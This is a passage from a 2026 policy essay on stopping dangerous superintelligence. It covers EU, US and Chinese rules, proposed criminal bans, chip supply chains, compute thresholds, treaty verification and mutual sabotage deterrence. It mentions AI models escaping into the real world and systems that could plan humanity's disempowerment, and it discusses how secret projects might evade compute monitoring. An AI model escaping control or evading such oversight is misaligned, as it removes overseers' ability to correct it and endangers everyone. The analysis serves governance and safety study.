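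It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents at all. It exempts research, testing and development on models not yet put on the market or into service. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but lawyers disagree about whether that exclusion applies to a model that escapes into the real world. The Commission told MLex (2026) that using a model inside the company might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute thinks the exemption cannot be read as a "regulatory black hole" for escaped models.

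The exemption matters even more for superintelligence than for these break-ins, because a superintelligence might be dangerous as soon as it exists, while a chatbot does most of its harm after customers start using it. Lagodinsky similarly told MLex that the risk comes with "technological availability" rather than public release.

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but if the company refuses, the Commission's remedy is another fine. Barry Scannell, an Irish technology lawyer, told MLex that the most the AI Office can do is impose fines. He also said it cannot keep a model off the European market, which is too strong given Article 93. A company that withdrew a model from sale in Europe could still run it in an American data center.

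### American and Chinese rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest of them, with revenue above $500 million a year, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law does not forbid any model, however dangerous. A developer might also fall below the threshold by finding a way to train with less computation.

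New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties and give companies 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature first passed a version that would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million.

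President Trump wants a single national AI policy instead of different rules in each state. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His order cannot overturn a state law; that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal that would have stopped states from enforcing such laws for years.

China's main rules on generative AI require companies to assess the security of services that could influence public opinion and to register their algorithms with the government. The rules do not apply to an organization that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, a gap much like Europe's research exemption. Chinese officials have more power over companies than these rules suggest. In November 2020, they halted the stock market debut of the payments company Ant Group two days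 before trading was due to begin. That power would probably be enough to stop a private laboratory that worried the leadership, but it would not restrain a project that the leadership wanted.

The newest American measure is a pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behavior, have an internal team test those controls, hire an outside auditor and put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight. The accord's name is misleading, because Trump told federal agencies the same day to call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The accord sets no limit on building AI that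 far exceeds human abilities.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

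A company that signed the accord and then ignored it would risk embarrassment, and perhaps lawsuits if it had told investors that it was complying. The audits could also expose an employee who was misusing the company's computers, even if its leaders suspected nothing. But a company or cult that never signed the accord has made no commitment to follow it.

### How large is a 3% fine?

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its November securities filing. At that rate, it would take in $68 billion a year, and the maximum European fine would be about $2 billion, or 11 days' revenue. In the same filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The fine would be about 0.2% of those commitments.

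The maximum could be much lower, because the Act uses turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only $1.4 billion. A full year at that rate would total $5.6 billion, making the maximum fine about $170 million. A fine based on last year's sales is a weak deterrent to a company growing this fast, and the companies closest to superintelligence may be growing fastest.

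The comparison shows how much Anthropic has staked on continuing. It doesn't show that the company could easily afford a fine, because spending commitments are not profits and Anthropic will pay them over many years. A fine also leaves the project running. If a company expects to keep what it builds, even a $2 billion fine that is sure to be imposed will deter it only from projects worth less than $2 billion to it.

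Companies have other reasons to obey. The Commission can fine them again, European customers may leave, and a public quarrel with regulators can frighten investors and staff. A company that does not believe the danger is real may treat the fine much like any other business cost, which is enough to make it fill in forms and hire safety auditors. But the fine would probably not make a company give up a race that it believed would decide its future.

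A fine of 3% of revenue would not deter a secret group that has no revenue, and raising it to 30% would greatly increase the pressure on Anthropic without changing that. The Commission could in principle fine a provider without revenue up to €15 million, but it would first have to find the group and show that the Act applied to it. A cult that never offers its model to anyone may not be a provider under the Act.

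### What is already a crime

Some people who want to use AI to kill are already breaking the law. In Britain, anyone who prepares an act of terrorism can go to prison for life, even if the attack never happens. Many countries also punish people who agree to commit murder and begin to carry out the plan. Prosecutors could use such laws against a doomsday cult that was training an AI to exterminate humanity, if they could prove the AI's purpose.

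These laws are poorly suited to the other builders. A company that accepts a 10% risk of disaster to beat a rival does not intend to kill anyone. A successionist may expect AI to take over peacefully. Either could deliberately create a dangerous superintelligence without committing any crime until somebody dies.

The charges would also depend on intentions, which are easy to hide. Police who found a cult with a room full of AI chips and no written plan might have nothing to charge it with. A law against the AI system itself would let the police act on what the cult had built.

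### Campaigns and bills for a ban

Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs the campaign group ControlAI, has repeatedly called for a ban on superintelligence. Miotti (2025), in *The AI Ban We Need*, compared superintelligence with the hole in the ozone layer, which stopped growing after countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that caused it. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argued that AI that could wipe out humanity is in no country's interest. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank, also recommends that Britain ban superintelligence development at home and then gather a coalition for a global ban.

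The ozone comparison is more encouraging about treaties in general than about one on AI. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and nobody wanted a hole in the ozone layer, but Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Miotti may still be right about governments' real interests, but a government that thinks it can control a superintelligence will not expect its own project to wipe out humanity. It would have to change its mind about the danger before it agreed to the ban.

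Members of Congress have proposed measures of very different strength:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a government testing program before deployment. Legisletter's *S. 2938* notes that violators would pay at least $1 million a day.
- In March 2026 the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) produced a draft bill to stop the construction of new AI data centers until safeguards were in place.
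- The Stop Rogue AI Act, from two members of the House of Representatives, would have a federal agency publish guidelines for using AI agents safely. Companies could ignore them, as Common Dreams points out.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would make developing or deploying a superintelligence a crime.

Of the measures in this section, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would do the most to an unwilling developer. It would impose up to 20 years in prison on individuals and a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forcing a company to dissolve. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety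 rules, and the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. Unlike a 3% fine, losing the whole company would outweigh almost anything its owners hoped to gain. Research on ordinary crime suggests that whether the threat deterred them would still depend mostly on how likely they thought they were to be caught.

### Objections to a ban

The hardest part of writing such a law is defining what it forbids. Sanders and Casar first define superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can easily be modified to do so. This is closer to the usual definition of AGI, and a prosecutor might argue that the best existing models already qualify. Their second definition, which covers systems that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", describes the real danger better, but nobody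 can safely test whether a system meets it.

The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence, including the ability to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction and to automate AI research. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), points out that the sponsors say current models can already automate research and hack into computers. If they are right, the bill would outlaw products that millions of people use. Schlangen also objects that it would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have caused, and would punish reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

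The objection about current products is strong, and the sponsors could meet it by defining the traits more narrowly. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. The other two objections are weaker. Governments routinely ban the possession of explosives and dangerous germs before anyone gets hurt, and a law that applied only after a superintelligence did harm might never be enforced. A law limited to intentional violations would cover the few people who want a catastrophe but miss the many more who would knowingly risk one. In criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so it describes this larger group fairly well. It may not describe a developer who sincerely sees no danger, so clear technical limits would be useful as well.

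A limit on computing would be easier to apply than a rule based on a developer's intent, because inspectors can estimate the operations in a training run from the number of chips and the time they run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes banning training runs above 10^24 operations. But the same amount of computing produces more capable models every year, so lawmakers would have to keep lowering the limit. The proposed agreement would also restrict some research into better training methods.

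Others think a ban would come too early. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A premature ban could delay medicines and other benefits, and a badly written one might discredit better laws later. Scher and colleagues concede that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technologies, but they argue that a ban becomes harder to enforce as chips spread and AI speeds up its own development. Congress could also repeal a mistaken ban, but it might be impossible to undo a superintelligence.

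Casar has heard the technology industry object that a mandatory American pause makes little sense without an international agreement. Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, agree that one country cannot achieve it alone. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, and that somebody else might catch up a couple of years into a pause by both countries. These are rough guesses, but they don't depend on American engineers moving abroad, because the foreign rivals are already at work.

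A national ban would be more effective against a project that had to stay in the country. A British law could close a laboratory in London but would not slow one in Shenzhen. A national ban might also make an international agreement easier to reach, since a government that had already banned superintelligence at home would have little to lose by asking others to do the same.

### What criminal law adds besides fear

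An arrest could stop even a developer who doesn't fear prison, if it came before the work was finished. In the United States, police can generally get a search warrant only if they have probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime. A tip that a group is training a superintelligence could therefore let detectives search its building, read its messages and trace its payments only if building one is a crime. Japan's police had no comparable law against making sarin when Aum Shinrikyo was producing it.

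The authorities could also seize the project's computers. Sanders and Casar's bill would outlaw possessing a banned system as well as developing one, so it would also cover a thief who stole a finished model. Seizure works best before training is complete, because afterwards somebody may have copied the files, and police can never be certain they have found every copy.

The bill would also cover people who fund a forbidden system, and most lenders would drop a customer rather than risk prison. Prosecutors could offer an accomplice a lighter sentence in return for evidence against the leaders.

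Making it a crime to deliberately build a dangerous superintelligence would also help employees who want to report it. SB 53's whistleblower protections mainly cover staff whose job is to manage serious safety risks. An ordinary engineer has to rely on general laws, which often protect people who report illegal acts but not people who report legal acts they consider dangerous. If the project were illegal, many more employees could report it without losing their jobs, and confidentiality agreements would be much harder to enforce against them.

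Harsh penalties could lead companies to hide incidents. Regulators know about the break-ins of 2026 largely because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them. Executives might have kept quiet if they had faced 20 years in prison for recklessness. American aviation regulators have dealt with this problem for decades by waiving penalties for many pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. An AI law could treat companies that report accidents similarly, while still punishing people who hide a forbidden project.

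Criminal law can also reach across borders, but only where governments cooperate. Extradition treaties generally require that the act be a serious crime in both countries. If Britain banned superintelligence and Canada did not, a British builder who fled to Toronto might be safe there. Each country that adopts the ban therefore leaves fugitives with fewer places to go, even if it has no AI industry. Extradition won't work against a builder whose own government protects them. Britain charged three Russian military intelligence officers over the Salisbury poisoning, but Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, and none has stood trial.

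## Can a determined builder be denied the chips and knowledge?

Even a builder whom no court can reach needs computers. Keeping computers away from them would work whatever they believed, without anyone having to prove what they intended. So far, the strongest AI systems take thousands of specialized chips that very few companies can make, contrary to Joy's warning in 2000 that the most dangerous technologies would soon require only knowledge. But developers need fewer chips every year to reach the same level of ability, and anyone with a finished system's files can copy them.

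### Why governments would start with chips

Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running an AI system, and researchers measure it in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). A developer also needs data and good ideas, but someone can copy those onto a memory stick and carry them away. Chips are physical objects, and making them depends on very few companies.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the supply chain for advanced AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce that memory. Governments could therefore track every new AI chip from the factory to the data center, and could halt production if tracking failed. Koopmanschap and Barten think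 nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today, because it would be too large and complex.

Big data centers are also easy to spot. Researchers usually measure their computing power in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts around the clock and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building that size. One program for spotting data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

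Chips are easier to trace through sales records than by satellite. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but it had located the buildings that house only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that its public search can miss obscure sites below 100 megawatts, which together might provide a lot of computing power.

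### What a leading model takes to train

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic revealed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Performing 10^26 operations in 100 days takes about 23,000 H100 chips, if each runs at half its theoretical speed. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 23,000 would cost roughly $730 million. Renting them for the 100 days might cost $110 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip per hour. Neither figure includes staff, data or the many experiments that come before the final run.

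The largest models take more computation. In an online discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov guessed that the model whose training Anthropic has postponed until January will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, or about 350,000 H100s running for 100 days. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that an American national project could assemble the equivalent of 27 million H100s, at a hardware cost of about $230 billion a year, and carry out about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days.

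At these prices, a few dozen large companies and perhaps as many governments could build a frontier model if someone sold or rented them the chips. A rich cult might raise $110 million, but it would also need engineers who could manage thousands of chips at once and a cloud company that didn't ask what the chips were for.

Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. It might need far more than any model has used so far, or a better method might produce one with less.

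### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, want a worldwide halt. In November 2025 they published a full draft of a treaty to establish one. The United States and China would lead it, and each could veto decisions. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had learned to build superintelligence safely.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
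|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing, and only listed methods are allowed |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only at a declared site that inspectors monitor |

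The limits on training and on chips reinforce each other. Sixteen H100s working at half speed would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations, but about four years to reach 10^24. A group that stayed just under the limit on chips could therefore break the main ban only very slowly.

Under the treaty, governments would have 120 days to register their chip clusters and move them to declared sites. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors saw them destroyed. Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. The treaty's technical staff could make exceptions for work they judged safe, such as medical software and self-driving cars.

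The draft also avoids criminal law's problem of proving intent. Its definition of superintelligence, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, is as hard to test as the one in Sanders and Casar's bill. But the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence, so inspectors would have to prove only how the chips were used.

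Scher and colleagues believed that the treaty would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when they wrote it. They are frank about how it could fail:

- A country that never joined might build a superintelligence, or a member might do so in secret.
- A member might quit openly and put its chips straight to work. Destroying the chips would leave other countries much more time to respond, but the draft keeps them so that people can go on using existing AI.
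- A single discovery might sharply reduce the compute required. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold.
- Researchers might find an entirely different approach that hardly needs AI chips.

Leaders who suspected a secret rival project might then have to choose between trusting the treaty and abandoning it to build a superintelligence themselves. Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for such a treaty did not exist in 2025. President Trump has since rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

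Delay has already weakened the limits in the draft. If developers became six times more efficient in the year after it appeared, 10^24 operations would now achieve about as much as 6 × 10^24 did then. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, took less compute than that. Other proposals set their bans as high as 10^27 operations, which is a thousand times MIRI's limit and ten times the compute that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took.

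### Checking what the chips are doing

A treaty's inspectors would have to find existing chips, track new ones and check that chips at declared sites were not used for anything forbidden. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how to do the last of these. The owner logs every job the chips perform. Inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results match the log. If the genuine jobs account for nearly all of the chips' time, too little is left for a forbidden training run.

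Enforcing MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations would require very accurate records of chip use. A site with 10,000 H100s working at half speed can perform about 4 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. The limit is just over 2% of that, so a violation could go undetected if the records left 3% of the chips' time unexplained. Under a limit of 10^26, the same site could not commit a violation in 100 days even if it used every chip for the attempt.

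Inspectors could also restrict the flow of data between groups of chips. A group of 128, for instance, might have fast connections inside the group but only a slow one to the outside. It could still answer users' questions, which takes little communication, but it could not work efficiently with other groups to train a large model. A tamper-resistant processor attached to each chip could also record or limit the chip's work. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

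Most of the other techniques Scher and colleagues studied need years of development. Until those are ready, inspectors could do much of the work in person by counting chips and installing cameras. Governments would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most valuable buildings. Nearly all governments already accept inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the researchers admit that checks on AI could leak sensitive information.

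Koopmanschap and Barten judge that inspectors could keep control of declared sites and newly made chips even if the compute limit had to fall far. In the worst case, they could cut the power to a declared site. Finding hidden chips gets much harder as the limit falls, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are many more of them. For example, equipment equal to 100 H100s fits in a shipping container.

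*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes some detection methods that don't depend on the size of the site. Records of who has held each chip would show that chips were missing even if a cheat spread them over many small sites, and an employee could report the project. Inspectors might also check a data center's building plans for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

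### Would anyone notice a secret project?

Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody deliberately concealed them. They rely on one study for that figure, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. If a government actively hid its site, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 10,000 could complete 10^26 operations in about eight months, and one with 100,000 could do so in less than a month.

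*AI 2040*, a scenario published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the most detailed attempt to put odds on a secret project. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, inspect each other's data centers and make all AI research public. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the planners think investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% of today's stock would be about 300,000 chips, which together could perform 10^26 operations in eight days.

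*Additional research for Plan A* quotes an estimate that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence. The middle estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. It is that large because the scenario assumes the world will have far more chips by then.

Even so, AI Futures Project puts the chance that a secret project would stay hidden and advance fast enough to win at less than 10%. It expects the open projects to have so much more compute that the hidden one would fall behind. A reader objected that China might still gain from signing and cheating, since the deal would slow America whether or not the secret project succeeded. But the deal would also slow China's open projects, and China could lose the agreement if it were caught. A more serious weakness of the estimate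 is that there is no record of past secret AI projects to check it against. AI Futures Project says its team disagreed about the subject and remains very uncertain.

A chip shortage makes discovery more likely by making a secret project take longer. Suppose defectors, intelligence services and inspectors together have a 30% chance of exposing a project in any year. A one-year project would have a 70% chance of staying hidden, and a five-year project only about 17%. This calculation assumes that the chance of exposure each year is independent. That was not true of the Soviet germ program, where the same secrecy protected everyone for about 17 years.

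### Can governments withhold the knowledge?

Limits on chips would soon achieve little if research continued, because better methods let people do more with the chips they have. MIRI's draft would therefore ban research that advances AI in general. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to enforce or support such a ban, including interviews, search warrants, automated checks of companies' code and sting operations.

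The main difficulty is that researchers can develop useful improvements with little computing power. Scher cites a study of the improvements that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Building a leading model still requires large experiments. Many ideas that work in a small test fail at full size, so researchers have to repeat the promising ones with far more compute, which makes the researchers easier to catch. Skilled people are also scarce. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands can advance the frontier, which is few enough for governments to know who most of them are.

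Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find hidden projects. Since 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2 billion to people who reported fraud, giving them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collected. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards to people who expose secret programs, along with asylum for them and their families.

Making the research illegal might by itself slow progress a great deal. Scher informally guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, as investors withdrew and most scientists obeyed the law. If a 90% cut in effort slowed progress proportionally, efficiency would improve by about 20% a year instead of sixfold. Progress might slow less than that, because the remaining researchers would probably work on the most promising ideas.

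Plan A, by contrast, would publish all AI research, so that no company or country could hide a breakthrough, and rely on a shortage of chips to keep secret projects behind. It would also hold back most improvements in method, because methods, unlike chips, spread to secret projects. Publishing makes companies easier to watch, but it also helps anyone who has escaped the controls.

Both plans become harder to enforce as AI takes over the research. A secret project today needs rare experts, who might have doubts, talk to their families or defect. If AI could do all their work, the project would need only chips and a copy of the AI.

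### How fast the requirement shrinks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that the compute developers need for the same result falls about sixfold every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 4.6 × 10^23 in three years, which is 216 (6 × 6 × 6) times less. Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of threefold a year. The table shows how many H100s a developer would need to match today's 10^26 model in a 100-day run, again at half speed.

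| Years from now | Operations if efficiency rises sixfold a year | H100s | Operations if it rises threefold a year | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 23,000 | 10^26 | 23,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3,900 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 7,800 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 650 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2,600 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 110 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 870 |

At the faster rate, a project that needs $730 million worth of chips today would need only about $3.4 million worth in three years. Those chips would fit in a shipping container or two, instead of a site that satellites could easily find. A training run that now exceeds MIRI's limit by a factor of a hundred would also fall below it.

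These rates are averages and may overstate what a small group would gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a new design makes a small run only 1.1 times more efficient but a large one four times more efficient. A group with 110 chips might therefore miss some of the gains that a big company gets. But Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, expects that progress may speed up as AI does more of the research into better methods.

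IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's December disclosure, includes McCandlish's comments. Some of the models that Anthropic trained with fewer than 10^26 operations were among the most capable in the world when they came out. McCandlish said a legal threshold of 10^26 would miss such models, and that a rule based on it alone had failed to cover the Hugging Face break-in. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, lowering the limit tenfold offsets only about 15 months of progress.

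backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for most treaties that depend on monitoring compute, since dangerous models might soon be within reach of clusters that nobody monitors. Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered most of its models, not all, and that the most powerful ones probably took more. What matters for a treaty, he argued, is the compute at which the more dangerous abilities appear. He is right that the disclosure doesn't reveal that number. It does show that outsiders had overestimated how much compute leading companies need, so a treaty with a fixed limit would need some way to lower it quickly.

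Developers have looked for a measure that tracks ability more closely. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set limits using pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He found the score useful, but warned that it leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn skills such as coding and solving science problems. Such limits might help companies that want to slow down together, but they would not restrain a secret project, because only the developer can measure its model's loss.

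### Released and stolen models

Someone who gets hold of a finished model doesn't have to train one. The makers of an open-weight model publish its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone can download and alter them. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best private ones. If private companies built a dangerous system and that gap stayed the same, people who couldn't have trained it might be running something similar within a year.

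The gap depends on whether companies choose to publish their models and whether governments let them. A ban on publishing would work only on future models, because nobody can recall files that people have already downloaded. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, many of them openly available. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using these models, and would ban only large amounts of further training.

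The maker of an open model may have trained it to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with bad intentions can retrain it to comply, using far less compute than the original training took. Today's open models are not superintelligent, but a cult that retrained one would have a more obedient assistant, which might help with research on building a superintelligence.

Theft could immediately close the gap between private and public models. Scher doubts that AI companies' security would withstand a well-equipped government. A thief might be unable to improve the stolen system, but could run it on far fewer chips than were needed to train it. AI is hard to create and easy to copy, which answers a question raised by Joy's comparison with germ weapons. Denying chips to everyone except a few careful developers would therefore fail if those developers could not protect their models from theft.

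### What export controls have done to China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Some chips have reached China anyway, but the rules still have some effect, as did the nuclear export controls that Khan got around.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's computing power. Indictments and news investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. In one place, 660,000 H100s could carry out 10^26 operations in under four days. Export controls have not kept China from getting enough chips for a leading model.

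China remains far behind in total computing power, however. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts its supply at the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is roughly an eighth of the world's supply, and it includes foreign computers that Chinese companies rent over the internet. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that China has excellent engineers but cannot make the best chips in the quantity or quality it needs. It also found that gaps in American policy and enforcement had wasted some of America's advantage.

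Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in other countries without importing any, which was one of the largest gaps in export controls. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for advanced chips that go into data centers supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The effect will depend on how many licenses officials grant and how well they check who a data center's customers are.

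Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). China is also building a replacement. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of the country's largest AI data centers, which uses Huawei's chips, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest.

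Smuggling would be harder if chips could report their location. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) suggested that American officials require foreign buyers to prove periodically that their chips are not in China. Regulators could then see which chips had disappeared and who had sold them. A treaty would need similar records, so export controls may be useful practice for enforcing a treaty.

China is a rich country with its own chip industry, thousands of AI researchers and a government that wants to catch up. The strictest controls so far have delayed it by months, or perhaps a year or two. They should work much better against a cult or a small country with none of these advantages.

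### Which builders would run out of chips?

For now, small groups that want a catastrophe are the easiest to stop, because they can't train a leading model and the models they can download are not superintelligent. That could change within a few years of the first superintelligence. Suppose training the first one takes 10^29 operations, which the national project imagined by Epoch AI could achieve. If efficiency kept rising sixfold a year, about 110 H100s could train an equivalent model after seven years. At threefold a year, it would take about eleven. A leak could eliminate the wait, while a ban on research could lengthen it.

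Smaller countries depend on foreign chips as completely as Libya depended on foreign centrifuges. If the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands agreed to deny such a country chips and cloud services, it probably could not build a superintelligence before its suppliers did. They would have to start early, because chips already in the country would keep working for years.

A successionist at a large AI company may already have permission to use thousands of chips every day and doesn't need to buy any, so export rules and treaties do little to stop them. Their employer has to control what each employee can run. Colleagues would probably notice if 23,000 chips were diverted to a private project for three months, but they might not notice if it were 110.

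In practice, it is easy to deny chips to companies that merely want to win the race or that see no danger, because their sites are enormous, their suppliers know them and they obey most laws. Whether they lose access to chips depends on whether their governments want them to.

Nobody else can deny chips to the American government. The United States has far more computing power within its borders than any rival, and its allies make most of the equipment. China is more vulnerable, but the chips it already has would keep a large project running for years. Limiting either country would require its consent, unless a rival were prepared to destroy its data centers.

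## Could rival states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects?

No court or export rule can stop the American or Chinese government from building a superintelligence, but each could threaten to wreck the other's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named this balance of threats Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They modeled the name on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

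### Why a state might attack a data center

If the United States built a superintelligence and kept control of it, the United States could use the system to invent weapons that upset the nuclear balance, such as a way to track every Chinese missile submarine. China would then have to rely on American goodwill. If the United States lost control, the system might destroy China along with everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that China would have reason to stop the project in either case, and that the United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese one. A government that doesn't believe AI could escape control might still accept this argument, because it would fear domination.

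Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the first superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world. China was only about six months behind in 2025, could probably steal the leading model, and might protect its nuclear forces well enough to strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a lead of a few months could become decisive once AI systems did all the research themselves, which they call an "intelligence recursion". Nobody knows who is right, but a frightened government might sabotage a rival's project anyway.

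Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of increasingly severe attacks:

| Step | What a rival might do |
|---|---|
| Spying | Read an AI company's messages and files |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupt the training data, or make chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disable a data center's cooling or power supply, or delete code |
| Physical attack | Bomb the data center or its power plant |
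| Wider conflict | Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI |

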